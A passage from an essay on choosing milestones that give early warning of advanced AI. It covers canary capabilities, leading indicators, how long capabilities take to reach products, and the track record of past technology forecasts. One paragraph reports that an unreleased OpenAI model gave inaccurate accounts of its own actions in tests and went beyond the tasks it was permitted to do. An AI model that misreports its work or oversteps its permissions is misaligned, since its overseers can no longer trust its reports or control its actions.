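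Lizka is more comfortable with natural units, such as the profit an AI agent earns, how much faster people work with AI help, or a model's *time horizon*. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. Consumer technology has many natural units, but they often measure the business as well as the technology's ability. A robotaxi company that doubles its fleet may double its rides without changing its software. The share of rides that need human help is closer to a measure of ability.

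Even a good rate can mislead if progress in AI changes the mix of tasks being measured. *Toward Better AI Milestones* proposed, among other measures, the percentage of open requests on public software projects that an AI can resolve. As AI improves, it will resolve the easy requests and leave open only those it cannot handle, so the percentage will stay close to zero however good AI becomes. David Glazer, who commented on the essay, suggested measuring the percentage of closed requests that AI had resolved. That avoids the problem, but the essay's author describes the result as a noisy, trailing indicator. Similarly, if a robotaxi company moves into harder cities as its cars improve, the share of rides that need help may hardly change.

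### Cremer and Whittlestone's map of abilities

These tests can rule out bad milestones but don't help find good ones. Cremer and Whittlestone propose a three-step method for finding candidates.

1. **Experts name missing capabilities.** The researchers do not ask for milestones on the way to human-level AI, since nobody is an expert on that. They ask machine-learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, and psychologists which human capacities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone, namely overcoming it. A survey of a larger group can check whether other experts agree.
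2. **Experts arrange the capabilities in a map.** They draw arrows between them, and an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Each expert can draw a map before the group merges them, or the group can draw one together and vote where it cannot agree.
3. **The group looks for canaries.** A capability qualifies if many arrows lead out of it, or if it is a bottleneck, the only way to reach something important. How many arrows count as "many" is a matter of judgement.

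Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning AI that performs like an average adult on the cognitive measures that economically relevant tasks require. For the first step they used interviews that Cremer had held in 2019 and early 2020 with 25 people. Fifteen worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science, and the rest were philosophers, cognitive psychologists, mathematicians, computational neuroscientists and an engineer. They named 40 limitations of deep learning, the method behind today's language models. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the map themselves, without a panel, and call it "far from definitive". Three canaries came out of it:

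- *Variable binding* is the ability to represent the parts of a situation separately, so that different things can fill the same role, as any number can take the place of *x* in algebra. They thought that grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory all depend on it.
- *Flexible memory* means storing knowledge, recognising when it applies and reusing it. It would allow a system to keep learning and to revise old interpretations when new information arrives.
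- *Positing unobservables* is the use of concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or somebody's intention.

Memory is also on the 2023 essay's list of missing abilities, which is mildly encouraging because its author reached it by a different route. Grammar is less encouraging. One of the 40 limitations was an insufficient ability to construct and take apart sentences by grammatical rules. Language models now routinely write grammatical sentences, so if the map is right, variable binding should have come first. Whether it did is hard to tell, because Cremer and Whittlestone did not specify a test for it. Their canaries are abilities, and somebody still has to turn each one into a milestone with clear wording and no degenerate solution.

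They acknowledge other limits. A poorly understood capability may consist of several smaller ones, and adding one newly discovered arrow to the map can create a new canary. The map is also less reliable when the target is more abstract. It could direct attention to the wrong research if it is wrong, or speed up the developments it was meant to warn of if it is right. The method assumes some delay between a canary and what follows it, though they accept that some canaries might lead to very rapid progress. They suggest a low threshold for including a capability, because they would rather watch a few useless canaries than miss a real one. They think that only trying the method and tracking its predictions will show how accurate it is.

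### What economists can test

Economists looking for signs of a recession have an advantage over anyone looking for signs of advanced AI, because there have been many recessions. In 1938, Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns of the US National Bureau of Economic Research went through several hundred statistical series and picked out the 21 that had been the most reliable signs of recovery from a slump.

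Economists still choose leading indicators on the same principle. To assess building permits, for example, an economist checks whether the number of permits fell before each past recession and how many months earlier, then counts the times it fell and no recession followed. The economist also wants a reason for the connection (builders need a permit before they start work) and figures that come out promptly.

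An indicator that passes can still give a false signal later. The Conference Board, a business research group, combines ten such indicators in its Leading Economic Index for the United States. The index fell month after month from spring 2022 to early 2024, but there was no recession in that time.

Even a perfect record would be limited evidence, since the United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases. If an indicator has come first *n* times out of *n*, the rule gives it a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of coming first next time. Twelve out of twelve gives 13/14, or about 93%. In the bookkeeper example, a miss was strongly reassuring only if the milestone had a 95% chance of preceding advanced AI. Under this rule, an indicator would have to precede 18 recessions in a row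 to justify that figure. For advanced AI, *n* is zero, so the rule gives 1/2, which is the assumption it starts from.

Forecasters can partly make up for the missing cycles by testing proposed signs against smaller advances in AI. Lizka suggests judging benchmarks by how well they predict the order in which AI will master different tasks. A forecaster could test any proposed sign in a similar way, by listing fifty tasks that AI has learned since 2020 and checking whether the sign appeared before the tasks it was supposed to predict. This would produce a record of hits and false alarms, though the final steps to advanced AI may not resemble the earlier ones.

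A dependency map supplies the other part of the economists' method, a reason to expect one thing before another. Forecasters can also check it one arrow at a time, long before advanced AI arrives. If B appears while A is still missing, the arrow from A to B was wrong, or at least A was not necessary for B, and the rest of the map deserves less trust.

Another approach is to describe possible futures first and then look for indicators that would distinguish them. Newman (2025) does this in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* with a slow path and a fast one. On the slow path, scarce data and trouble with problems that are not neatly self-contained hold AI back, and by 2035 it has had no transformative effect. On the fast path, synthetic data, AI that speeds up AI research and breakthroughs in continuous learning could lead to AGI by 2028. (*What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* defines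 AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity.) The risk with this approach is that the world follows neither path.

Finally, forecasters can build a record of their own. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly surveys a group of experts about AI's capabilities, adoption and impact. As the short-range questions resolve, a panel like this can show which members forecast well. Their opinions on long-range milestones might then deserve more weight, though accuracy about the next year doesn't guarantee accuracy about the next twenty.

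### Informative or merely famous

In December 2023 Google's chief executive said that a version of Gemini, the company's language model, had scored 90.0% on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding benchmark and was "the first model to outperform human experts" on it. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) reports that Mark Zuckerberg soon boasted about the score of Meta's model, Llama. Google announced its result as a first, and the press covered it widely, but neither fact makes the result informative.

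Who chose the milestone, and when, matters more. A company can run its model on dozens of benchmarks and then decide which result to announce. A forecaster who chose one benchmark and one threshold a year earlier, and wrote down what reaching it would show, could not pick the milestone to fit the results.

Choosing a milestone in advance also restrains sceptics. *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a program passes it, and people who now understand how the program works decide that the test never required intelligence. Sometimes they are right, as they were about chess, but they could say the same about any test. Sceptics can avoid the suspicion that they would dismiss any result by recording beforehand how much reaching the milestone would raise their forecast and how much missing it would lower it.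 If reaching it then seems less impressive than they expected, they at least have to explain what was wrong with their earlier estimate.

A milestone is also more credible if people who disagree about advanced AI agree on it. This seldom happens, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with its sceptical and concerned participants. One exception is Etzioni's proposed milestone of a program that formulates its own learning problems, which his critic on LessWrong also accepted. They agreed on it before such a program existed, and it would show an ability that AI lacked. It meets most of the requirements for an informative milestone but is poorly defined, because nobody said how many problems the program must formulate, how hard they must be, or how much human help it may have.

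### "Self-driving cars are here", rewritten

The same gaps make "self-driving cars are here" impossible to settle. It can seem obviously true to a passenger in San Francisco and obviously false to a driver in rural Montana. The table restates the claim as a milestone, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Wording | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One company completes at least a million paid robotaxi rides, and at least 99% of the rides it begins reach their destination without any human help | Demonstrations, and large services that depend on their staff |
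| Place | Los Angeles County, between any two addresses on public roads, freeways included; the company declines at most 1% of requests because of the route, weather or roadworks | A service that accepts only easy trips |
| Date | 1 January to 31 March 2029 | A prediction that is always about to come true |
| Permitted human help | On the remaining 1% of rides, remote staff may advise the car but not steer or brake; staff go out to the car on at most one ride in 10,000 | Drivers who have moved from the car to an office |
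| Source of data | Filings with the California Public Utilities Commission for the number of rides; company logs, checked by an independent auditor, for everything else | Press releases |

The milestone requires a million rides in the county so that the percentages are reliable. That number is deliberately easy to reach. California's robotaxis already provide more rides than that in a month, so a milestone based only on volume would add little. The limits on human help and declined trips are what make the milestone difficult. Before adopting the 1% limit, a forecaster should find out how often companies help their cars now. If the rate is already below 1%, reaching the milestone would be uninformative.

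Two more rules prevent arguments later. If the company refuses to open its logs, the milestone counts as missed. If a regulator forbids the service, as California did on its freeways, the milestone counts as neither reached nor missed, unless the cars' own failures caused the ban.

A company could still meet this milestone without much general driving ability if it mapped every street in the county in great detail and sent staff out each morning to record the roadworks. That is fine if the question is whether people in Los Angeles can rely on robotaxis, but to test whether cars can cope with unfamiliar streets, the milestone should specify a city where the company began driving less than six months before.

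The auditor should publish the counts every quarter, starting now. A fall in the share of rides needing help from 5% to 2% would be informative even though it would not meet the milestone. Because the counts always cover the same county, expansion into harder cities could not offset the improvement.

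## How long a capability takes to reach consumers

Even a well-defined milestone only gives a date for a product. AI may have been able to do the task years earlier, or it may still need help from staff whom the customer never sees. Anyone who treats the product as a sign of advanced AI has to estimate the gap between the capability and the product and find out what caused it.

### From a demonstration to a habit

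Suppose a laboratory shows visitors an assistant that books an entire holiday. The hypothetical milestone described earlier required a million customers to use such an assistant, and a lot has to happen after the demonstration before that many people use it.

A demonstration shows only that the system can succeed once, under conditions its developers chose. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, advises readers to laugh at anyone who promises to change the world in two years with a barely working demo that has "PhD students baby-sitting it behind the scenes". Such helpers make a capability seem to arrive earlier than it does. A company may also delay a demonstration for reasons unrelated to ability, such as keeping an idea from competitors.

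The capability must then become reliable. If a booking takes 20 steps and the assistant gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes about 82% of its bookings (0.99²⁰), so nearly one customer in five has a problem. To reduce that to one in a hundred, it must get each step right 99.95% of the time. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) calls this the "capability-reliability gap."

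A delay here is some evidence about AI, because an unreliable assistant lacks an ability it needs. But some of the delay comes from testing. To be 95% sure that the assistant fails on fewer than one trip in 10,000, developers need about 30,000 test trips without a failure, however good the assistant is.

Products can also go on sale before they are reliable. The software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Staff whom customers never see can also make up for unreliable software. They can correct bookings before the customer sees them, for example, and robotaxi companies employ people to advise cars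 that get stuck.

Cost can hold back a product that works. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* gives the price of Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as $10 per million tokens (words or parts of words) that it reads and $50 per million that it writes. A holiday-booking assistant that read two million tokens of hotel pages and wrote 200,000 would cost $30 per booking, before any discounts. If few customers would pay that, the company has to wait for cheaper computing or use investors' money to launch sooner. With that subsidy, it could charge $5 and lose $25 on every booking, years before the product could cover its costs.

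The holiday assistant runs on phones people already own, whereas a household robot needs factories and suppliers. Hardware can also hold back a sound idea. In 1985 Brooks and two researchers in Toulouse independently worked out how a robot can correct its map when it recognises a place it has visited. The idea took about thirty years to start becoming practical. Hundreds of people improved the method, but large-scale use also needed cheap graphics chips, which manufacturers were making for other kinds of AI.

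Regulation and liability can delay a product too, as the limits on AI doctors show. Lax rules, or an exemption like Utah's, can let a product reach consumers early. Institutions can even start a boom without any technical advance. Fortune (2025) gives the example of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system. Biometrics were not new, but a public authority set standards and took on the risk, so individuals no longer had to judge whether the technology was reliable.

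Finally, people have to change their habits. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the big gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically.

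Obstacles make missing a milestone less informative, while shortcuts make reaching it less informative. In the AI bookkeeper example, the milestone had a probability of 0.5 if advanced AI was near and 0.05 if it was not. Suppose there is an even chance that lawmakers forbid AI bookkeeping, regardless of what AI can do. Both probabilities halve, so reaching the milestone still has a likelihood ratio of 10 and raises a 30% forecast to 81%. But a miss now lowers the forecast to only 25% instead of 18%, because the law may be the reason for the miss.

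Suppose that AI bookkeeping is legal, but there is a 10% chance that a company whose AI isn't good enough will secretly use human bookkeepers to reach the milestone. Missing the milestone lowers the forecast to 18%, as it did originally, but reaching it raises the forecast only to 62%. So sceptics should rule out obstacles such as laws and prices before citing a missing product, and enthusiasts should rule out hidden human labour before citing a new one.

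### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks (2026) gives rough figures for these delays in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay of 1 August. The essay describes four processes that run at different speeds and attributes many bad predictions to people jumping from one to another.

| Process | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| A research idea becomes a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | Artificial neurons: first model in 1943, recognisably modern form in 1960, breakthrough in labelling images in 2012 |
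| Hype spreads | No figure | AI agents: absent from San Francisco's bus advertisements in mid-2025, on most of them a year later |
| A solid product reaches mass use | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux, a free operating system: development began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
| A technology reshapes the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Domestic electricity, container shipping |

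The first process can end in what he calls a gold rush, when major improvements to the same basic idea arrive every six months or so. Someone watching a laboratory during a gold rush may expect products to improve and spread at the same pace.

Self-driving cars are Brooks's main example of how slowly hardware spreads. He heard a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012, and in a Waymo in San Francisco the night before he wrote the essay. That ride ended in the wrong place, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support. By then Waymo was licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in the city, which he considers tiny compared with the number of cars there.

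Brooks offers these estimates as rules of thumb from cases he picked, and they depend on which dates he counts as the start and end. For example, Linux was running many of the web's servers long before Microsoft adopted it. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different mistake" and wanted to be among the chosen. That may be true of some enthusiasts, but it doesn't show whether adoption has sped up.

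### Slow diffusion and fast chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish *invention* (new AI methods), *innovation* (products that use the methods), *adoption* (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and *diffusion* (the wider spread of use through society, often along with changes to organisations, norms and laws). They think each stage has its own speed limit.

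In work where mistakes have serious consequences, safety concerns limit how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most still relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. In less dangerous work, people may try AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

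Chatbots are the best evidence that a capability can reach consumers quickly. They need no new hardware, so developers can offer one to anybody with a phone on the day it is ready. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, less than four years after its launch. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history, and that adoption has been speeding up over time. Brooks's figure of 20 years for software fits ChatGPT only if the count starts long before its release or continues until firms have rebuilt their work around it.

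Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion". In their guide, they criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram or Netflix. Two months is too short for people to change how they work, and social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until other people join. They point out that ChatGPT had apparently reached only 200 million users a year later. The figure is now about six times as high, so the slowdown did not last, but they are still right that the number of users is a poor measure of how much people use a product, since someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as a weekly user. They concede that instant availability has removed one bottleneck and probably made diffusion slightly faster.

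Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, so they do not argue that slow diffusion is a sign of weak AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply that opposes their view, makes the related point that gradual effects do not show that AI is like earlier technologies. A forecaster who accepts the argument for slow diffusion should therefore infer very little about AI's abilities from adoption figures. The date when customers can first buy a working product is more useful, because it comes before most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

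### What developers have and what they sell

Even that date may come long after the capability, because developers have models that the public cannot use. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April, but gave access only to a restricted group of partners. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic attributed the decision to restrict access to the model's "large increase in capabilities". Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 was the only earlier model that a developer had at first withheld entirely from the public, and that OpenAI did so as a precaution because it did not know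 what the effects would be.

On 9 June Anthropic released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. According to mythos.one, Fable 5 routes high-risk questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to another model. The public therefore waited 15 weeks longer than Anthropic's staff and still did not get the abilities that had caused the delay. An Anthropic risk report says the company was using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data while most customers had no access to it.

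OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some tests the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Outsiders cannot tell whether a product is late because the AI is hard to control or because it is not good enough.

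The gap between when a capability is developed and when consumers get it may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Some people at the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, a consumer milestone that needed such a model could be delayed indefinitely and might never arrive.

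Outsiders can still learn about these models in other ways. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published some of the company's internal measurements. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test, and that models below 0.8 showed transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity.

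Pachocki also warned that AI-driven research could produce a rapid series of advances in the first stage of training "as soon as 2027". He does not say that advanced AI would follow, but if it did so soon afterwards, many consumer products would arrive too late to serve as leading indicators of it.

### When a milestone comes too late to warn

Let *R* be the time from the first appearance of a capability in a laboratory to the first appearance of advanced AI in a laboratory. Let *L* be the product lag, the time from the same starting point to the consumer milestone. Then:

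Lead time = *R* − *L*

If *L* is longer than *R*, the lead time is negative, meaning the milestone comes after the event it was meant to predict. *R* ends in the laboratory because the danger may begin there. As an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The timeline below is invented. Its milestone is again the AI bookkeeper's year of work for a thousand small firms, and it includes two alternative dates for advanced AI.

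| Date | Event | Months since the capability appeared |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | An unreleased model keeps accurate accounts in a laboratory's tests | 0 |
| September 2027 | The developer finishes its safety tests and releases the model | 6 |
| March 2028 | A software company launches a bookkeeping product | 12 |
| September 2028 | An insurer agrees to cover the product's mistakes | 18 |
| January 2029 | The thousandth firm signs up | 22 |
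| June 2029 | *Fast case: advanced AI exists in a laboratory* | 27 |
| January 2030 | The thousand firms complete their year, and the product reaches the milestone | 34 |
| March 2035 | *Slow case: advanced AI exists in a laboratory* | 96 |

The milestone gives warning only in the slow case, where the lead time is 96 − 34, or 62 months. In the fast case it is 27 − 34, or minus seven months, so the milestone comes after advanced AI. A forecaster who checked in May 2029 would find that no AI bookkeeper had reached the milestone, and might lower the forecast one month before advanced AI arrived.

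A positive lead time may still be too short. If preparations take three years, the bookkeeper gives enough warning only if *R* is at least 70 months (34 + 36). AI could shorten the lag by helping to write the product's software, but it cannot shorten the year of bookkeeping.

That year is part of the lag only because the milestone requires it. If the milestone were ten firms for three months, starting at the launch in March 2028, the product could reach it in June 2028, a year before advanced AI in the fast case. The evidence would be weaker, since ten firms might have unusually simple accounts and three months might not include a tax return. A forecaster has to decide how much certainty to give up to have evidence 19 months earlier.

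Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts two accounts of AI progress that differ on whether the fast case is plausible. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, so consumer products might not come first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI improves through feedback from real-world use, so products have to spread before AI can become much more advanced.

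Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits driving well but coding less well. They point out that cars had to drive on real roads to collect the data that improved them, and that safety kept this process slow for more than two decades. In coding, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview on the company's own software months before the public had anything comparable, without needing a consumer product.

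## How past technology predictions turned out

A milestone's lead time depends on when the milestone occurs and when advanced AI arrives, and both dates are forecasts until the events happen. In the bookkeeping example, if advanced AI came a year later than in the fast case, the milestone would precede it by five months instead of following it by seven. Forecasters need to know how far off such dates usually are, and researchers have checked more than a thousand old technology forecasts to find out. The hit rates they report range from 14% to 89%, largely because they disagree about what counts as a hit.

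### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had a panel check the list. Eight judges from science and industry rated each item on a five-point scale (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). An item counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45% of the items passed. Business computers and satellite broadcasts to the home did best, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

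Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these predictions. Muehlhauser thinks they meant that they expected that share to come true, though they might only have meant that they found most of the predictions plausible. His reason is that the book also lists 25 "less likely" items, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have put the hundred main items higher than that. Someone who gave every item a 92% chance, when 45% came true, would have a mean squared error of 0.47. Giving every item a 50% chance would have produced an error of 0.25.

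Nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we can't tell how hard the items were to predict. Some items, such as new techniques for keeping physically fit, are also too vague to score with confidence. The overall figure still seems fairly stable. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, scored the list himself and found that 49% of the items had clearly occurred and another quarter had come close, though he had worked with Albright and already knew the panel's result.

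Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did much better than half. He attributes this to the steady fall in computing's price and rise in its capability, which anyone could see in 1967.

Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, writes that a person in 1966 who projected past progress in materials, transport, drugs and lifestyles would have expected far more than happened. Electronics was the one big area where such a person would have expected too little. Kay's account can be true even though most of what Kahn and Wiener predicted about computers did happen, because a hit rate does not count the many developments they did not predict. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives wireless telephony as an example of a technology whose success surprised even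 some of the people who invented and promoted it.

### What counts as a hit

Three other studies used more formal rules. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) began as a project for the US Department of Defense and analysed about 300 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the same approach to technology, economics, population, energy and other subjects. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) took predictions about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including one novel.

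| Study | Forecasts checked | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations due by 2000 | Judges' average rating was "okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 on technology | The event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond that |
| Mullins | 435, all at least ten years ahead | The same 30% rule, unless the forecast gave its own range | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
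| Kott and Perconti | 81 on ground warfare | Experts judged that a working system existed by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 is right if the event happens between 1997 and 2003, so an event that comes much too early is a miss. Kott and Perconti did not penalise early arrival. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have robot scouts by 2020, and the first one appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give this forecast full marks, but it would fail under the 30% rule because the scout did not appear within about seven years of 2020.

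They also used a different standard for the technology. A prediction counted as true if the system had passed its tests as a finished prototype, gone on sale or entered at least experimental use in any technologically developed country. They did not require armies to adopt it, because an army may wait for a war before it buys. This is again the distinction between a capability and a product, which Mullins illustrates with flying cars. A prediction that flying cars would exist by 2010 was right, since people had built some, but a prediction that they would be commonplace was wrong.

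There are some reasons to be cautious about Kott and Perconti's 76% hit rate. They published it in 2018, two years before the forecasts' deadline. All ten assessors were senior scientists employed by the US Army. Kott and Perconti both worked at the Army's research laboratory, and they concluded that such forecasts could help managers choose what research to fund. Not all the forecasts were independent. One predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another predicted that no aircraft would have one, so one of the two was bound to be right. When Kott and Perconti asked only whether a forecast had pointed to a promising line of research, the hit rate rose to 89%.

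### Early, late and never

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for long-term forecasts. Mullins's finding covers only events that eventually occurred, because Mullins measures error as the number of years between the forecast date and the date of the event. If an event still hasn't happened, the forecast counts as a miss in the hit rate but is left out of the comparison between early and late, although it is the clearest case of a forecast that was too early. The finding therefore may not contradict the common impression that technology forecasts are too optimistic.

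The two studies differ on long horizons. Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply beyond ten years, while Mullins found almost no change, with hit rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. However, the 30% rule allows a 30-year forecast 18 years of leeway and a ten-year forecast only six, so a level hit rate means that errors grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. The results may differ because Open Philanthropy picked the documents for Mullins's study partly for their analytical rigour.

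In both studies, forecasts based on numerical trends did better than expert opinion. In Mullins's sample, 48% of forecasts from quantitative trend analysis succeeded, but only 16% of those from experts did. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation study, however, so the low figure may reflect that study rather than experts in general. Some of its predictions had already come true when they were made. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. Success rates also varied widely among the quantitative documents, from 20% to 68%.

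Fye and colleagues found that the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but that quantitative methods were better for predicting when. For a consumer milestone, this suggests asking experts whether AI will ever do the task, then using a trend to estimate the date.

Neither approach shows which individual forecasts to trust. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that the defence project grew to 1,055 checked forecasts, but the researchers still could not build a model that predicted which ones would be accurate. Mullins also failed to build one. Expertise may not help much either. Wise's *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976) found that fewer than half of the American predictions from that period had come true or were coming true, and that technical expertise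 was at best weakly related to accuracy.

A trend also has to measure the right thing. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output had doubled and extended the pattern to technology and even thought. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reasons similarly from the exponential improvement of microchips. He accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that the next one takes over and improves faster. He therefore expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

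Hines reports that Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and just 3% were wrong. Hines also puts the accuracy of his own group's forecasts at about 67%, well above the 49% he gave Kahn and Wiener when he set out to grade strictly. These are different lists of predictions, so the gap doesn't prove that people grade their own work generously. But it is reason enough not to conclude from Kurzweil's 78% and Albright's 45% that Kurzweil is the better forecaster.

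### Brooks and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks, whose four time scales explain why he expects products to be slow, also marks his own work, but he does so in public. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year until 2050. He uses three abbreviations:

- NET 2028 means that the event will happen no earlier than 2028.
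- BY 2028 means that it will happen by that year.
- NIML means "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concludes that his predictions held up pretty well, though they were a little too optimistic overall.

A NET ("no earlier than") prediction is correct if the event doesn't happen before the stated year. A forecaster can make one very safe by choosing an early year or an event that is much harder than it looks. Even a correct one gives no idea how long the wait will be. In 2018 Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5%, so he was right, but he now calls even that date "probably wildly optimistic". Anyone who took 2027 as an estimate of when they would reach 30% would have been badly wrong.

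Brooks's tables contain about three dozen "no earlier than" dates and only ten "by" dates. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in August 2026, he scored seven dates ahead of time because he considered the outcomes certain. Six were "no earlier than" dates for 2027 or 2028, which he marked correct because the events were nowhere near happening. The seventh was a prediction that paying customers would be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, and it failed.

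Brooks's record still has some value, because many of his predictions contradicted what other people were promising. He keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none came true on time. He took a risk by setting later dates than people with far more engineers and money. Wise found that predictions of a continuing status quo were no more accurate than predictions of change, so betting against change is not always safe. Brooks has shown that he judged the promoters well. Testing whether he can also estimate when things will happen would require predictions that give both an earliest and a latest date.

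Only five of his predictions have both. One is that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks counts large language models as fulfilling it in 2023. That is generous, since these models are a form of deep learning. In the same scorecard, he describes them as built on the same sort of networks, with many more layers.

### Does a robotaxi with remote help count?

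Brooks is much stricter about robotaxis. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not mark the prediction as wrong, because people can intervene. Waymo has customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can give a car instructions, and gig workers who close doors left open. Brooks calls such cases "hemming and hawing", where a company delivers something that resembles the promised achievement but isn't what people expected.

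There is a good argument for his position. When he made the prediction, people generally understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no further instructions from a human. The savings from removing drivers also shrink if a company has to pay remote staff instead. (Brooks has a commercial interest in the distinction, since he co-founded a company whose warehouse robots work without remote operators.)

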